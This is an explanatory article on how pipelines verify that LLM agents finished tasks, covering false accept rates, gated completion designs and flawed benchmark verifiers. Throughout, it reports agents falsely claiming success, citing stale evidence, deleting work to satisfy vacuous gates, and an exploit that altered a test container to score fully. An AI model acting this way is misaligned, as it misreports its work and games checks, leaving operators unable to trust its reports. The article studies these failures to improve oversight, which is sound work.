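# Verifier error in LLM agent pipelines and the limits of claiming zero false task completion

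## What it means to check that an agent's task is complete

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by using tools over several steps, with the result of each step shaping the next. It may query a database, edit files, run commands or click through a web page. The agent ends by making a completion claim, which is a closing message or "done" signal stating that it has finished. Operators who run thousands of tasks cannot check every claim by hand, so they use a verifier, a program or another model that automatically passes or rejects the work. A gate is a point in the pipeline that work can get past only if a verifier passes it.

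Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund. The agent finds the order and writes that the money is on its way, but the shop's database contains no refund. The agent's message is the completion claim, while the database holds the actual state, which determines whether the customer gets the money. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, may end with the agent saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the shop closes the refund request because of the agent's message, it has recorded a false completion, which is a task marked as done although its goal has not been met.

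Agents often make unfounded claims about their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. That figure includes errors other than false completions, such as miscounting the files created. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) documents the same mismatch between what agents claim and the actual state of the task on two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld.

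### What each kind of verifier reads

Every verifier compares the work with a specification, which is the set of criteria it actually uses to decide whether the task is complete. The specification may omit part of what the user wanted, and the verifier may lack the information needed to apply it correctly. Pipelines use four main kinds of verifier, which differ mostly in what they read.

A test suite runs the agent's code and compares its behaviour with expected results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, a solution succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. But an agent can pass the tests without finishing the task. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done". The code was fine, but the agent had pushed it to a different branch from the one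 the user's pull request tracked, so the pull request did not receive the changes.

A state check examines the environment after the agent has stopped. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores simulated customer-service conversations by comparing the final database with a goal state. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the two sums the customer asked about. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass and still break the shop's policy by issuing the return before the customer confirmed it.

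A model judge is a language model that reads the transcript, the finished work, or both, and grades them against written criteria. Anthropic's sample refund task uses both a judge and a state check. The state check tests whether there is a refund with the status "processed", and the judge grades qualities such as how clearly the agent explained the resolution.

An evidence gate reads records of checks, such as test logs, and lets a task advance only if those records are fresh and belong to the current version of the work. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) presents one for coding agents and calls the admissible evidence "proof", though this does not mean proof that the program is correct. Requiring fresh evidence guards against a failure that has occurred in practice. Another agent in the collection of Yang and colleagues pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and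 healthy", when the healthy result belonged to an older version and the new build had not yet started. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for multi-agent systems, where an agent may only propose completion and a read-only verifier decides whether to accept it.

### False accepts, false rejects and their denominators

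Work can be correct or wrong, and the verifier can pass or reject it, which gives four combinations. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 refund requests and gets 90 right.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | 88 | 2 (false rejects) | 90 |
| Work is wrong | 4 (false completions) | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The false accept rate α is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier passes, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The false reject rate β is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 2 of 90, or about 2%. The true completion rate θ is 90%, and the reported completion rate p, the share of all outputs that the verifier passes, is 92%. In daily operation the shop sees only the bottom row. Filling in the rows above it takes a reference check, a separate and more trusted but still fallible judgement of the same work, such as an expert's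 review.

False completions can be counted as a share of all tasks or of accepted tasks, and people often confuse the two. Here they are 4 of all 100 tasks, which measures how much of the workload went wrong unnoticed. They are also 4 of the 92 accepted tasks, which is the chance that a task marked "done" is not done. Anyone relying on the mark needs this second rate. The two rates are close in this example, but they can differ widely when the agent is weak. If an agent gets only 10 requests in 100 right, a verifier with the same α of 40% passes 36 of the 90 failures. If it also passes all 10 correct refunds, false completions make up 36% of all tasks and 78% of the accepted ones.

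Some publications instead report false success claims as a share of failed tasks. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, reports that agents falsely claimed success in 15% to 34% of failed attempts across three agent set-ups. This amounts to an α for a pipeline that accepts the agent's claims without a verifier.

### What agents had read before they reported success

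Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, recorded what agents claimed and what they had looked at before making those claims. The study used a live data service whose storage sites belong to independent operators. Data takes time to move between sites, so the service can accept a request well before its effect appears. In the placement task, an agent had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. Seven language models made eight attempts each, for a total of 56. A separate program polled the service every three seconds and recorded success if the target site held the expected number of bytes within 30 seconds. The agents never saw this program's readings, but they had tools for reading the same kind of state.

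The program found 33 placements done and 23 not done. The agents claimed success on 24 of the completed placements and 21 of the incomplete ones. The 21 tasks falsely reported as done make up 38% of all tasks, 47% of the tasks that agents reported as done, and 91% of the failures.

The agent reported success without looking at the result in only one of these 21 trials. In six, it read the state, found nothing at the target and still reported success. In five, it took the successful submission of the transfer job as evidence that the file had arrived, while the target still held zero bytes. In four, it mistook the parent directory's nonzero total for the file's. In the remaining five, the file arrived after the deadline.

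The late arrivals are the most forgivable failures, since the standard prompt did not give the agents the deadline. (The paper's separate deadline analysis counts four of them, not five.) They also show how much the failure count depends on the specification. Orzechowski and colleagues re-scored the same 56 trials at other time limits, and their counts imply that no placement would have met a 10-second limit and 36 would have met a 40-second limit. Nineteen failed at every limit because the agent had ordered no transfer or had aimed it at the wrong target.

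Telling an agent exactly what counts as done helps it complete the task, but does less to prevent it from claiming success when it fails. In a follow-up comparison, the researchers gave agents the target, the condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking. Failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 trials, but the agents still reported six of the eight as complete.

Orzechowski and colleagues also applied other ways of deciding to the original 56 placements.

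| Basis for accepting the task | Failures accepted (α) | Successes not accepted (β) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 of 23 | 9 of 33 |
| No alarm from service calls or health signals | 14 of 23 | 1 of 33 |
| Model judge reading the transcript | 0 of 23 | 20 of 33 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 of 23 | 0 of 33 |

The model judge's α of zero seems less impressive given its β, although four of the 20 successes it missed were outputs that the researchers could not parse. In a second task, deleting a file from every site, the judge accepted none of the 16 failures and none of the 40 successes, and any verifier that accepts nothing has an α of zero. The single state reading made almost no errors on placement but accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions. The polling program has no row of its own because it supplied the reference, so it has zero errors by construction.

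In new runs, the researchers used that program as a gate. They ran 112 placement trials, half with an artificial delay in the transfer. Of these, 109 ended in an accepted completion, many only after a first attempt had failed. The other three ended with an explicit statement that the system had not established success. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) calls such an ending a stall and proves, under stated assumptions, that its own design cannot produce a false completion. Later observations contradicted none of the 109 accepted placements, a result compatible with an error rate of up to 3.4% at 95% confidence. But those observations relied on the same byte count as the gate, so a file with the right length and the wrong contents would have passed both checks.

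### Finished work that the agent does not report

Nine of the 33 successful placements ended without a completion claim. *MCAIR* (2026) uses two binary values to describe mismatches in either direction between what an agent did and what it reported. The value φ_exec is 1 if the agent completed the task, and φ_report is 1 if the agent claimed completion in its final report. The agent overstates its work when φ_report > φ_exec and understates it when φ_exec > φ_report. Under this definition, an agent that fails and reports the failure is faithful, since both values are 0.

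Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, measured both mismatches on 152 web tasks. They built six mock sites, including a bookstore, a hotel search and a rail ticket office, whose pages write an entry to an event log whenever the user or agent takes a step such as choosing a date or adding an item to the basket. Each task lists the entries it requires, with their details, and the agent succeeds only if the log contains them all. The researchers recorded the agent's completion signal separately. They ran 24 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and prompts, once each. Converted from rates into tasks, four of the pairings look like this:

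| Model and harness | Signalled done | Done according to the log | Signalled but not done | Done but not signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 152 | 90 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 152 | 125 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 70 | 87 | 1 | 18 |
| Fara-1.5 27B, Fara | 95 | 95 | 11 | 11 |

GPT-5.6 Luna under OpenManus signalled completion on every task, but according to the log it had completed only 59% of them. A signal that is always given can't show which tasks are done. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved the same way under OpenManus, but under OpenHands it made almost no false claims and didn't signal completion on 18 of the 87 tasks it solved, so the accuracy of the signal depends on the harness as well as the model. Fara claimed exactly as many completions as it achieved, but its claims and outcomes disagree on 22 tasks, so comparing only the totals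 would make its claims look accurate.

Emelyanov and colleagues associate unreported success with agents that work from screenshots, several of which failed to report between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they solved. They say agents that read the page's underlying structure report nearly everything they solve, but in their own OpenHands results, the model MiniMax M2.7 read page text and still failed to report 21 of the 56 tasks it solved. Some of these missing reports may be crashes, because the benchmark counts a run that ends in a harness error as not completed. *CodeActionBench* separates missing claims from wrong ones because a budget limit can also cut an agent off before it reports.

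Agents sometimes finish a task and fail to report it even when no crash or cut-off stops them. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studies embodied agents, which move about and handle objects in an environment. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only four such episodes. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked a coding agent whether it would submit when its work first passed one of its own tests. The agent agreed in 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its code already passed the hidden tests that decided the task. An outside rule that counted passing tests cut the cost of the runs by 36%, even when the agent had already been told to submit as soon as the fix worked.

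## What a claim of zero false completions depends on

Some developers claim that their pipeline cannot record a false completion. The most precise claim of this kind is the No-False-Success theorem in *Goal-Autopilot*, which the independent researcher Youwang Deng published in June 2026 with a working system, Autopilot, and a comparison covering 3,150 runs. The proof is short and valid, but it assumes that the verifier makes no errors, so operators can't use the theorem to determine how often the verifier errs.

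### How Autopilot decides that a task is done

Deng built Autopilot for agents that run unattended. Before the agent starts, a language model turns a goal written in ordinary English into a plan, which is an ordered series of states ending in DONE. Each state has its own check, which must be a command that the computer can run and that can fail. If the goal is a file called hello.py with a passing test, one check might look for the file and another might run the test.

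An auditor then compares the plan with the wording of the goal. First, a 61-line script checks, for example, that the plan mentions every Python file named in the goal, and that it includes a check on rejection if the goal is about rejecting unsafe input. If the script finds nothing wrong, a model judge reads both texts and looks for requirements missing from the plan. If the plan fails either stage, it never runs and Autopilot reports a stall.

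If the plan survives, a scheduler wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, a fresh session loads the saved plan, does one unit of work, runs the current check and records the result. If the check passes, the plan moves to the next state. If it fails, the agent tries a known fix or another reversible step, up to a fixed number of attempts, after which Autopilot records that it did not succeed. Autopilot reaches DONE only if every check along the way has run and passed, regardless of the agent's own opinion of its work.

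### The theorem and its three assumptions

Let G be the true condition for success, for instance that a function rejects every unsafe file path. Each state s in the plan has a condition g_s that should hold once the state is finished, and a check that tests for it. Deng assumes three things:

1. Gate soundness: whenever a check passes, its condition g_s really holds.
2. Floor enforcement: the only route to DONE runs through checks that executed and passed.
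3. Plan coverage: if all the conditions along the route hold, then G holds.

Suppose a run ends in DONE. Floor enforcement guarantees that every check on its route ran and passed. Gate soundness guarantees that the condition behind each passed check is true. Plan coverage guarantees that those conditions together imply G, so the agent has met the goal and the run is not a false completion. A check that wrongly rejects good work doesn't affect this argument, because it can only lead to a stall.

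Every false completion violates at least one of the three assumptions, so the rate of false completions is at most the sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail. Floor enforcement concerns the program that runs the plan, and a developer can establish it by inspecting and testing that program. The other two assumptions concern the verifier. A check can pass although its condition is false, or all the conditions can be true although the user didn't get what they asked for. Assuming that neither ever happens means assuming that α, the false accept rate, is zero for the whole plan.

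The definition of the conditions determines how much each of these two assumptions has to guarantee. Take a check that runs ten unit tests. If its condition is "these ten tests pass", gate soundness is trivially true, and plan coverage has to guarantee that a function passing all ten tests works. If the condition is "the function works", coverage is easy to satisfy, and soundness has to provide that guarantee. Under either definition, the function could pass all ten tests and still not work.

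Deng treats the first two assumptions as properties of the code and plan coverage as the weak point, which has to be measured. In early runs on seven small programming tasks, Autopilot recorded three false completions with the weakest model and no auditor, all caused by bad plans. One goal was an arithmetic evaluator that rejects malicious input, with tests, but the plan specified a function that adds two integers. The agent wrote a one-line addition function, every check passed, and Autopilot recorded DONE. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its third premise, plan coverage, was false.

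The auditor catches all three of those plans. However, its script looks for the kinds of omission Deng had already seen in them. Both of the auditor's stages also compare texts, so they can miss a plan that mentions every requirement but tests for them badly. Deng acknowledges this as a remaining risk. The auditor is itself a verifier, so it has its own false accept rate.

### Ten false completions in 1,050 runs

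With the auditor on, Deng first ran a pilot of 35 runs, using five models on the same seven tasks, and found no false completions. But only ten runs ended in DONE, so the zero is based on ten completion claims. Another 18 runs stalled, including all seven by the weakest model, and in the remaining seven the work was correct but Autopilot had not reported it as done. Even counted over all 35 runs, zero false completions is compatible with an underlying false-completion rate of about 8%.

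The main experiment used 70 tasks. Twenty were small programming problems with traps, such as a path-joining function whose obvious implementation lets a caller escape the intended folder. The other 50 were bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. Deng ran Autopilot and two baselines, Reflexion and StateFlow, on every task with three models and five random seeds, allowing ten minutes per run. Reflexion has the agent criticise its own attempts and try again. StateFlow leads the agent through a series of states, much as Autopilot does, but doesn't require an executed check before DONE. A separate test program for each task, which the systems never saw, served as the reference check.

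| Outcome | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported done, correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported done, wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Not reported done, correct | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Not reported done, not correct | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False completions among all runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| False completions among runs reported done | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(The paper prints 85 correct completions for Autopilot, but its row then adds up to 1,055 runs instead of 1,050. The success rate it gives for the trap tasks implies 80.)

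Deng's headline figure is the 0.95%, but Autopilot is wrong in one of every nine runs it reports as done. That is far better than the baselines, which are wrong about half the time, but the headline figure is also low because Autopilot seldom reports a run as done. The error count may also be slightly too low, because Deng's breakdown of the 928 stalls lists three runs that ended with the status "done" and that the reference program rejected. These are false completions by the definition used here, and including them would make 13 out of 93 runs reported as done.

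On the trap tasks, false completions made up 1.67% of Autopilot's runs and 3.33% of StateFlow's, a difference that chance could explain. Nearly all of Autopilot's advantage comes from SWE-bench Lite, where StateFlow recorded 253 false completions in 750 runs and Autopilot recorded five. But Autopilot solved none of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, so all five completions it reported there were false. A program that stalled on every task would have solved just as many with no false completions.

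In 866 of the 928 stalled runs, the auditor refused the plan before the agent did any work. The agent therefore started work in at most 184 runs, and 5.4% of those ended in a false completion. In the pilot, the auditor blocked 14 of 35 runs, and Deng counts seven of these, all with the stronger models, as overcautious.

All ten of the acknowledged false completions came from the strongest of the three models. Deng argues that Autopilot stalled with the two weaker models because they couldn't write code plausible enough to pass the checks, and takes this as evidence that the gate works. The result is less reassuring for anyone who plans to use a better model. The strongest model also produced 226 of StateFlow's 263 false completions and 78 of Reflexion's 85, presumably because it most often produced work that looked finished. A zero obtained with a weak agent may only mean that the agent never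 produced work that could test the checks. Capability can also remove the problem. Two strong models solved all seven of the small tasks with or without Autopilot, so there were no false completions for the gate to catch. The risk of false completion is probably greatest on tasks that a model can almost do.

### When a stall is better than a wrong answer

Deng defends the many stalls because an operator can see them and then read the log, try again or hand the task to a person. A wrong patch marked "done" gives no sign of a problem and may reach other software before anyone looks at it. For a pipeline that runs overnight, Deng therefore prefers 745 stalls and five wrong patches to StateFlow's 253 wrong patches. Operators who can tolerate more false completions can switch the auditor off.

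Whether this is a good trade depends on the value of each outcome. If a correct completion is worth v, a false one does harm c, and everything else counts as zero, Autopilot yields 80v − 10c and StateFlow 293v − 263c. Autopilot comes out ahead if c is more than about 0.84v, which means a false completion does at least nearly as much harm as a correct one does good. Many operators would accept that assumption. But once c exceeds 8v, Autopilot's total is negative and the operator would do better not to run it. Deng's argument therefore holds over a wide range of c, but not for the most dangerous tasks. The calculation also treats stalls as harmless. If someone has to deal with each one, c must be higher for Autopilot to come out ahead, because it leaves almost twice as many tasks unreported as StateFlow.

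### A guarantee that makes no assumption about the checks

A weaker result about completion can be proved without assuming that the checks are right. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which every step has a worker (the agent), a gate that the worker cannot alter, and a limit on the number of attempts. The gate reads the files the agent produced, never the agent's account of them. After each attempt, the system appends the gate's verdict to a log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so tampering with an entry is detectable unless the forger can also rewrite every later one.

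Their theorem on the soundness of "done" is that if a run ends as done, the log contains a pass verdict for every step. The proof follows from the program's structure. A run counts as done only if every step does, and only one line returns "done" for a step. The program reaches that line only if the verdict is a pass, and the line before it writes the verdict to the log. No branch of the program uses the agent's claim, so an agent can't get a step marked done just by claiming to have finished it.

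This is essentially Deng's second assumption, proved for a particular design. It is useful in practice because an outsider with only the run's files can confirm that a gate passed every step, without repeating the work or trusting the operator's description of it. But Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the theorem establishes that a pass exists, "not that the PASS was deserved".

A second theorem in the same paper concerns vacuous gates, whose conditions hold even when the work is missing altogether. An agent facing such a gate can delete the work and pass at the first attempt, and the log will contain a valid pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues had shipped a gate like this for a bookkeeping task. It required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category, and an account book with no transactions satisfies both conditions. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows,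 but no check enforced the ban until the developers added one that looks for the original transactions.

### Why a gate finds no errors in its own decisions

To publish its number of false completions, the shop with the refund agent might run its verifier again over the 92 requests marked "done". If the verifier passes all of them again, the shop will report zero, although the true number is four. It would still report zero if the verifier had passed nine of the ten failed refunds instead of four.

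The numerator of α is the number of outputs that the gate passes and the reference rejects. When the gate serves as its own reference, no output can be in both groups, so α is zero whether the gate is good or useless. A model judge or an unreliable test may change its verdict on a second run and produce a few apparent errors, but these measure its inconsistency. If a judge makes the same mistakes every time, its measured α will still be zero.

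Autopilot's results show the effect on real runs. Each of the ten false completions in the table had passed every check in its plan. If Deng had used those checks to count false completions, the experiment would have reported zero in 1,050 runs, which would have agreed with the theorem.

In practice, the circularity can be harder to spot. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif et al., 2026) presents a tool that audits web projects against 50 rules for safe deployment and repairs the violations. It accepts a repair only if the checker that found the violation now passes, whatever the coding agent reports. This guards against unfounded claims by the agent, and the checkers rejected 25 of 237 repairs reported as applied. But the same checkers can't reveal how many of the 212 accepted repairs were wrong. For example, the tool finds passwords left in the code by scanning for random-looking strings, and uses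 the same scan to confirm that they are gone. If the scan can't recognise a password, it will miss it both times. The paper avoids this circularity when it trains a model to predict whether a project will deploy, because it uses the outcomes of 684 real deployments instead of compliance with the rules.

One way to test a gate is to plant faults in correct work and count how many it passes. Testers normally exclude planted changes that turn out to be harmless. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the test becomes circular if every change the gate passes is treated as harmless, because this excludes exactly the faults the gate missed. The measured α is then zero however poor the gate is. They avoid this by deciding whether each change counts as a fault before running the gate. A zero can still be misleading if developers have repaired the gates using the same faults. After such repairs, their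 gates passed none of 171 familiar faults but 14 of 60 new ones.

### What an outside reference has to provide

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes it as the error that arises when the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Using a different judge doesn't fully solve the problem if that judge relies on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference was either a person's reading of the same X-ray the AI had seen or unclear.

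One commercial product in the review detected 92.3% of the disease when measured against people reading the same image, but 47.9% when measured against a separate three-dimensional scan read by people who didn't know the product's result. If a missed lesion counts as a false accept, α rises from about 8% to about 52%. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain part of the gap, but the X-ray itself limits what its readers can find. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study of human cadavers in which a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, and the three-dimensional scan showed 89%.

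A reference for an agent pipeline therefore has to use evidence that the gate didn't use and criteria that come from the user's goal. A second program that runs the same tests, or reads the same byte count as the file-transfer gate described earlier, will miss the same errors as the gate. So will a reviewer who works from the compiled plan. For the arithmetic evaluator, that reviewer would look for an addition function and find one. Machine-checked proofs can have the same weakness. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a pipeline's own proof checker accepted 99.1% of the generated programs, but only 1.9% had a proof tied to an outside specification.

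Human reviewers should also not know the gate's verdict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that raters who have seen a positive test result may search harder for signs of disease. A reviewer who has just read "all tests passed" may well search less hard for faults.

Deng's reference programs meet most of these requirements. One task asks for a counter that stays accurate when many parts of a program update it at once. The reference program checks the code for an explicit locking mechanism and then tests the counter under heavy simultaneous use, regardless of which checks the agent's plan contained. Before scoring anything, Deng also confirmed that the reference programs for the trap tasks reject the obvious wrong solutions.

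Even so, the first comparison wrongly showed both baselines making false claims in 100% of their runs. The agent software had rejected a start-up option, so no model ran, but the scripts exited normally and the test harness recorded a normal exit as "done". The reference programs correctly rejected the missing work, but no agent had claimed to have finished it. Deng noticed only because 100% looked too clean, and remarks that a similar bug producing a plausible 30% would have gone unchallenged. In an earlier batch, the reference itself rejected a correct solution because the agent had saved it in an unexpected folder. When a gate and a reference give different results, someone has to look at the case before counting it as a false completion.

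## How tests and state checks pass wrong work

A test or state check is an ordinary program, so it usually returns the same verdict for the same input. But it checks only the conditions its author wrote into it. If those conditions differ from what the user wanted, it makes the same mistake every time it runs.

Much of the evidence about such mistakes comes from benchmarks, because outsiders can often run a benchmark's verifier on work they know to be right or wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks and found defects in the verifiers of all six. Their main aim was to build a tool that writes verifiers automatically, but they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust.

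### Causes of wrong verdicts

Some verifiers leave out task requirements. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, an agent transfers transaction records between systems. The verifier checks five totals but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so an agent gets full marks even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Agents that check their own work leave similar gaps. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' runs on three benchmarks and found that many failures came at the very end, when the agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. The agents' criteria often missed real errors.

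Other programs check a proxy, something easier to measure than the result itself. Another task in Agents' Last Exam requires a statistical analysis of survival times. Its verifier searches the text of the agent's script for five patterns without running it, and all five can appear in a single line of code that never executes. Zhang and colleagues found that the verifier passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

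A proxy can also look like a real test. One task in TB-Science, a benchmark of research work, requires a function that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage on a plate 40 centimetres square. The task comes with a placeholder function that always returns the centre of the plate. When the researchers had the coding agent OpenCode write a verifier, it checked only that the answer was a valid point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas wrote a verifier that simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within three centimetres of each, and the placeholder failed at the first point.

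A program can also confirm the requested change and miss damage elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified guards against this by rerunning tests that passed before the agent's change. The research organisation METR (2026) asked project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had passed, and the maintainers still rejected some for breaking other code. A state check that compares the whole database with a goal state catches any stray change to a record, but it can't detect effects outside the database.

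The verdict also depends on the environment where the program runs. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks and scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and then relied on the output.

Crashes and flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, are common. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks, the official reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks when Zhang and colleagues ran it. Another ten tasks produced no verdict, and one environment didn't build. These failures occurred in the researchers' own set-up, so they don't show that the benchmark's published scores are wrong, but any operator who moves a test suite to new machines may have the same problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16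 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on Epoch's infrastructure, for example when a test needs network access. A crash usually causes a false reject, but it causes a false accept if the pipeline treats a missing verdict as a pass. A flaky test can also cause a false accept if the pipeline reruns it until it passes.

Finally, a check can be so narrow that it rejects correct work. In an airline task from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and asks for all her free baggage. The airline's policy allows her one bag. Claude Code, a coding agent that hadn't seen the policy, wrote a verifier that required zero bags and so rejected a correct booking. Model-written verifiers seem especially prone to this. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers Veritas wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although they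 rejected 89% of the damaged ones. Such errors raise only β, but a developer who loosens a check to avoid them may raise α.

### What the Veritas audit found

To test a verifier, Zhang and colleagues prepared attempts at each task whose correctness they could judge without it. If a benchmark supplied its reference solution as a patch or a list of actions, they could make these attempts by altering the solution mechanically. On tau2-bench, they made near-misses, which the verifier should reject, by removing one action or changing one value to a neighbouring one. Adding a harmless step, such as looking up a record, gave them an equivalent solution that the verifier should accept. They also submitted an attempt that did nothing. They then ran the real verifier on every attempt and manually examined the cases where its verdict differed from the intended one.

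Auditing Agents' Last Exam required a different approach, because each task has its own verifier and the 82 that the researchers audited contain about 43,000 lines of code. A language model read this code, looked for conditions that wrong work might satisfy and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each report, treating any doubt as a refutation, which left 158. Of these, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Another 19 were missing checks that the task required, and the rest involved crashes, undefined behaviour or inconsistent verdicts.

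The researchers then turned 70 of the reports into solutions and ran the verifiers on them. This confirmed 36 reports and refuted two. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks, or 33%. If every surviving report were right, 62 tasks would be defective. Because so few reports were refuted, many of the untested ones are probably right, though the defects that were easiest to demonstrate may also have been the clearest.

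| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a defect that a test run confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 pass wrong work or reject correct work |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with a piece missing |
| tau2-bench | 146 | 33 pass a near-miss, and 24 more can't tell doing nothing from success by comparing databases |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 pass work that violates a requirement |
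| TB-Science | 39 | 3 pass work that violates a requirement |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

(The paper's own summary lists 66 and 70 tasks for Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, but the researchers could use only 33 and 39 of them.)

These figures count tasks with a defect, so they don't measure α. A flawed verifier does no harm until an agent submits wrong work that the flaw lets through. On the two terminal benchmarks, the paper's counts give a rough estimate of α for the altered solutions. If every rejected solution was really wrong, Terminal-Bench's tests passed 10 of 99 wrong solutions and TB-Science's passed 5 of 105. But most of the alterations were crude, such as emptying a file or multiplying a number by 1.1, and a capable agent's mistakes may be harder to catch. On the 33 tau2-bench tasks where the verifier passed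 at least one near-miss, it caught only 53% of the near-misses on average.

In the other 24 tau2-bench tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the airline's database, so an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the right state. On 23 of these tasks the verifier checks nothing else, and such an agent gets full marks. No verifier rejected an equivalent solution on any of the 146 tasks.

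DeepSWE is a benchmark of long programming tasks, and its developers wrote its tests by hand to accept any implementation with the right behaviour. Zhang and colleagues consider these tests the strongest verifiers they examined. They removed one contiguous block of changes at a time from each reference patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of the shortened patches still got full marks. They call the shortened patches "incomplete by construction", but the removed code may have been unnecessary in some of the 36 cases. When they inspected the 44 altered solutions that passed on Terminal-Bench, 34 still met every requirement.

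MCP-Atlas, which tests agents' use of tools, is the only one of the six to rely on a model judge. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, a rule that an ordinary program would apply correctly every time. The judge rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 of the 500 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that the developers of 12 Python projects had already fixed, and it reuses the tests that came with each fix. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject a different solution that is correct or accept one that is wrong. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks in 2024. They flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68% of the screened tasks and selected the 500 in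 SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

A year after this screening, the UTBoost study found that 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that passed wrong patches, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task didn't mention. For example, the tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't name, so a correct solution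 that uses another name fails. Other tests covered work that wasn't in the task description. One SymPy task describes a single problem, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit provides almost no evidence about false accepts, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that pass wrong work are more likely to belong to tasks that o3 seemed to solve reliably, which OpenAI didn't audit.

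OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Further tests showed this after GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Memorization makes the score a poor guide to how often a model will solve problems it hasn't seen, though a completion that uses a remembered fix isn't false if the fix is correct.

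OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people had checked the benchmark's tests for relevance and flakiness. By July, OpenAI had retracted that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description asks for one space but whose hidden test expects two.

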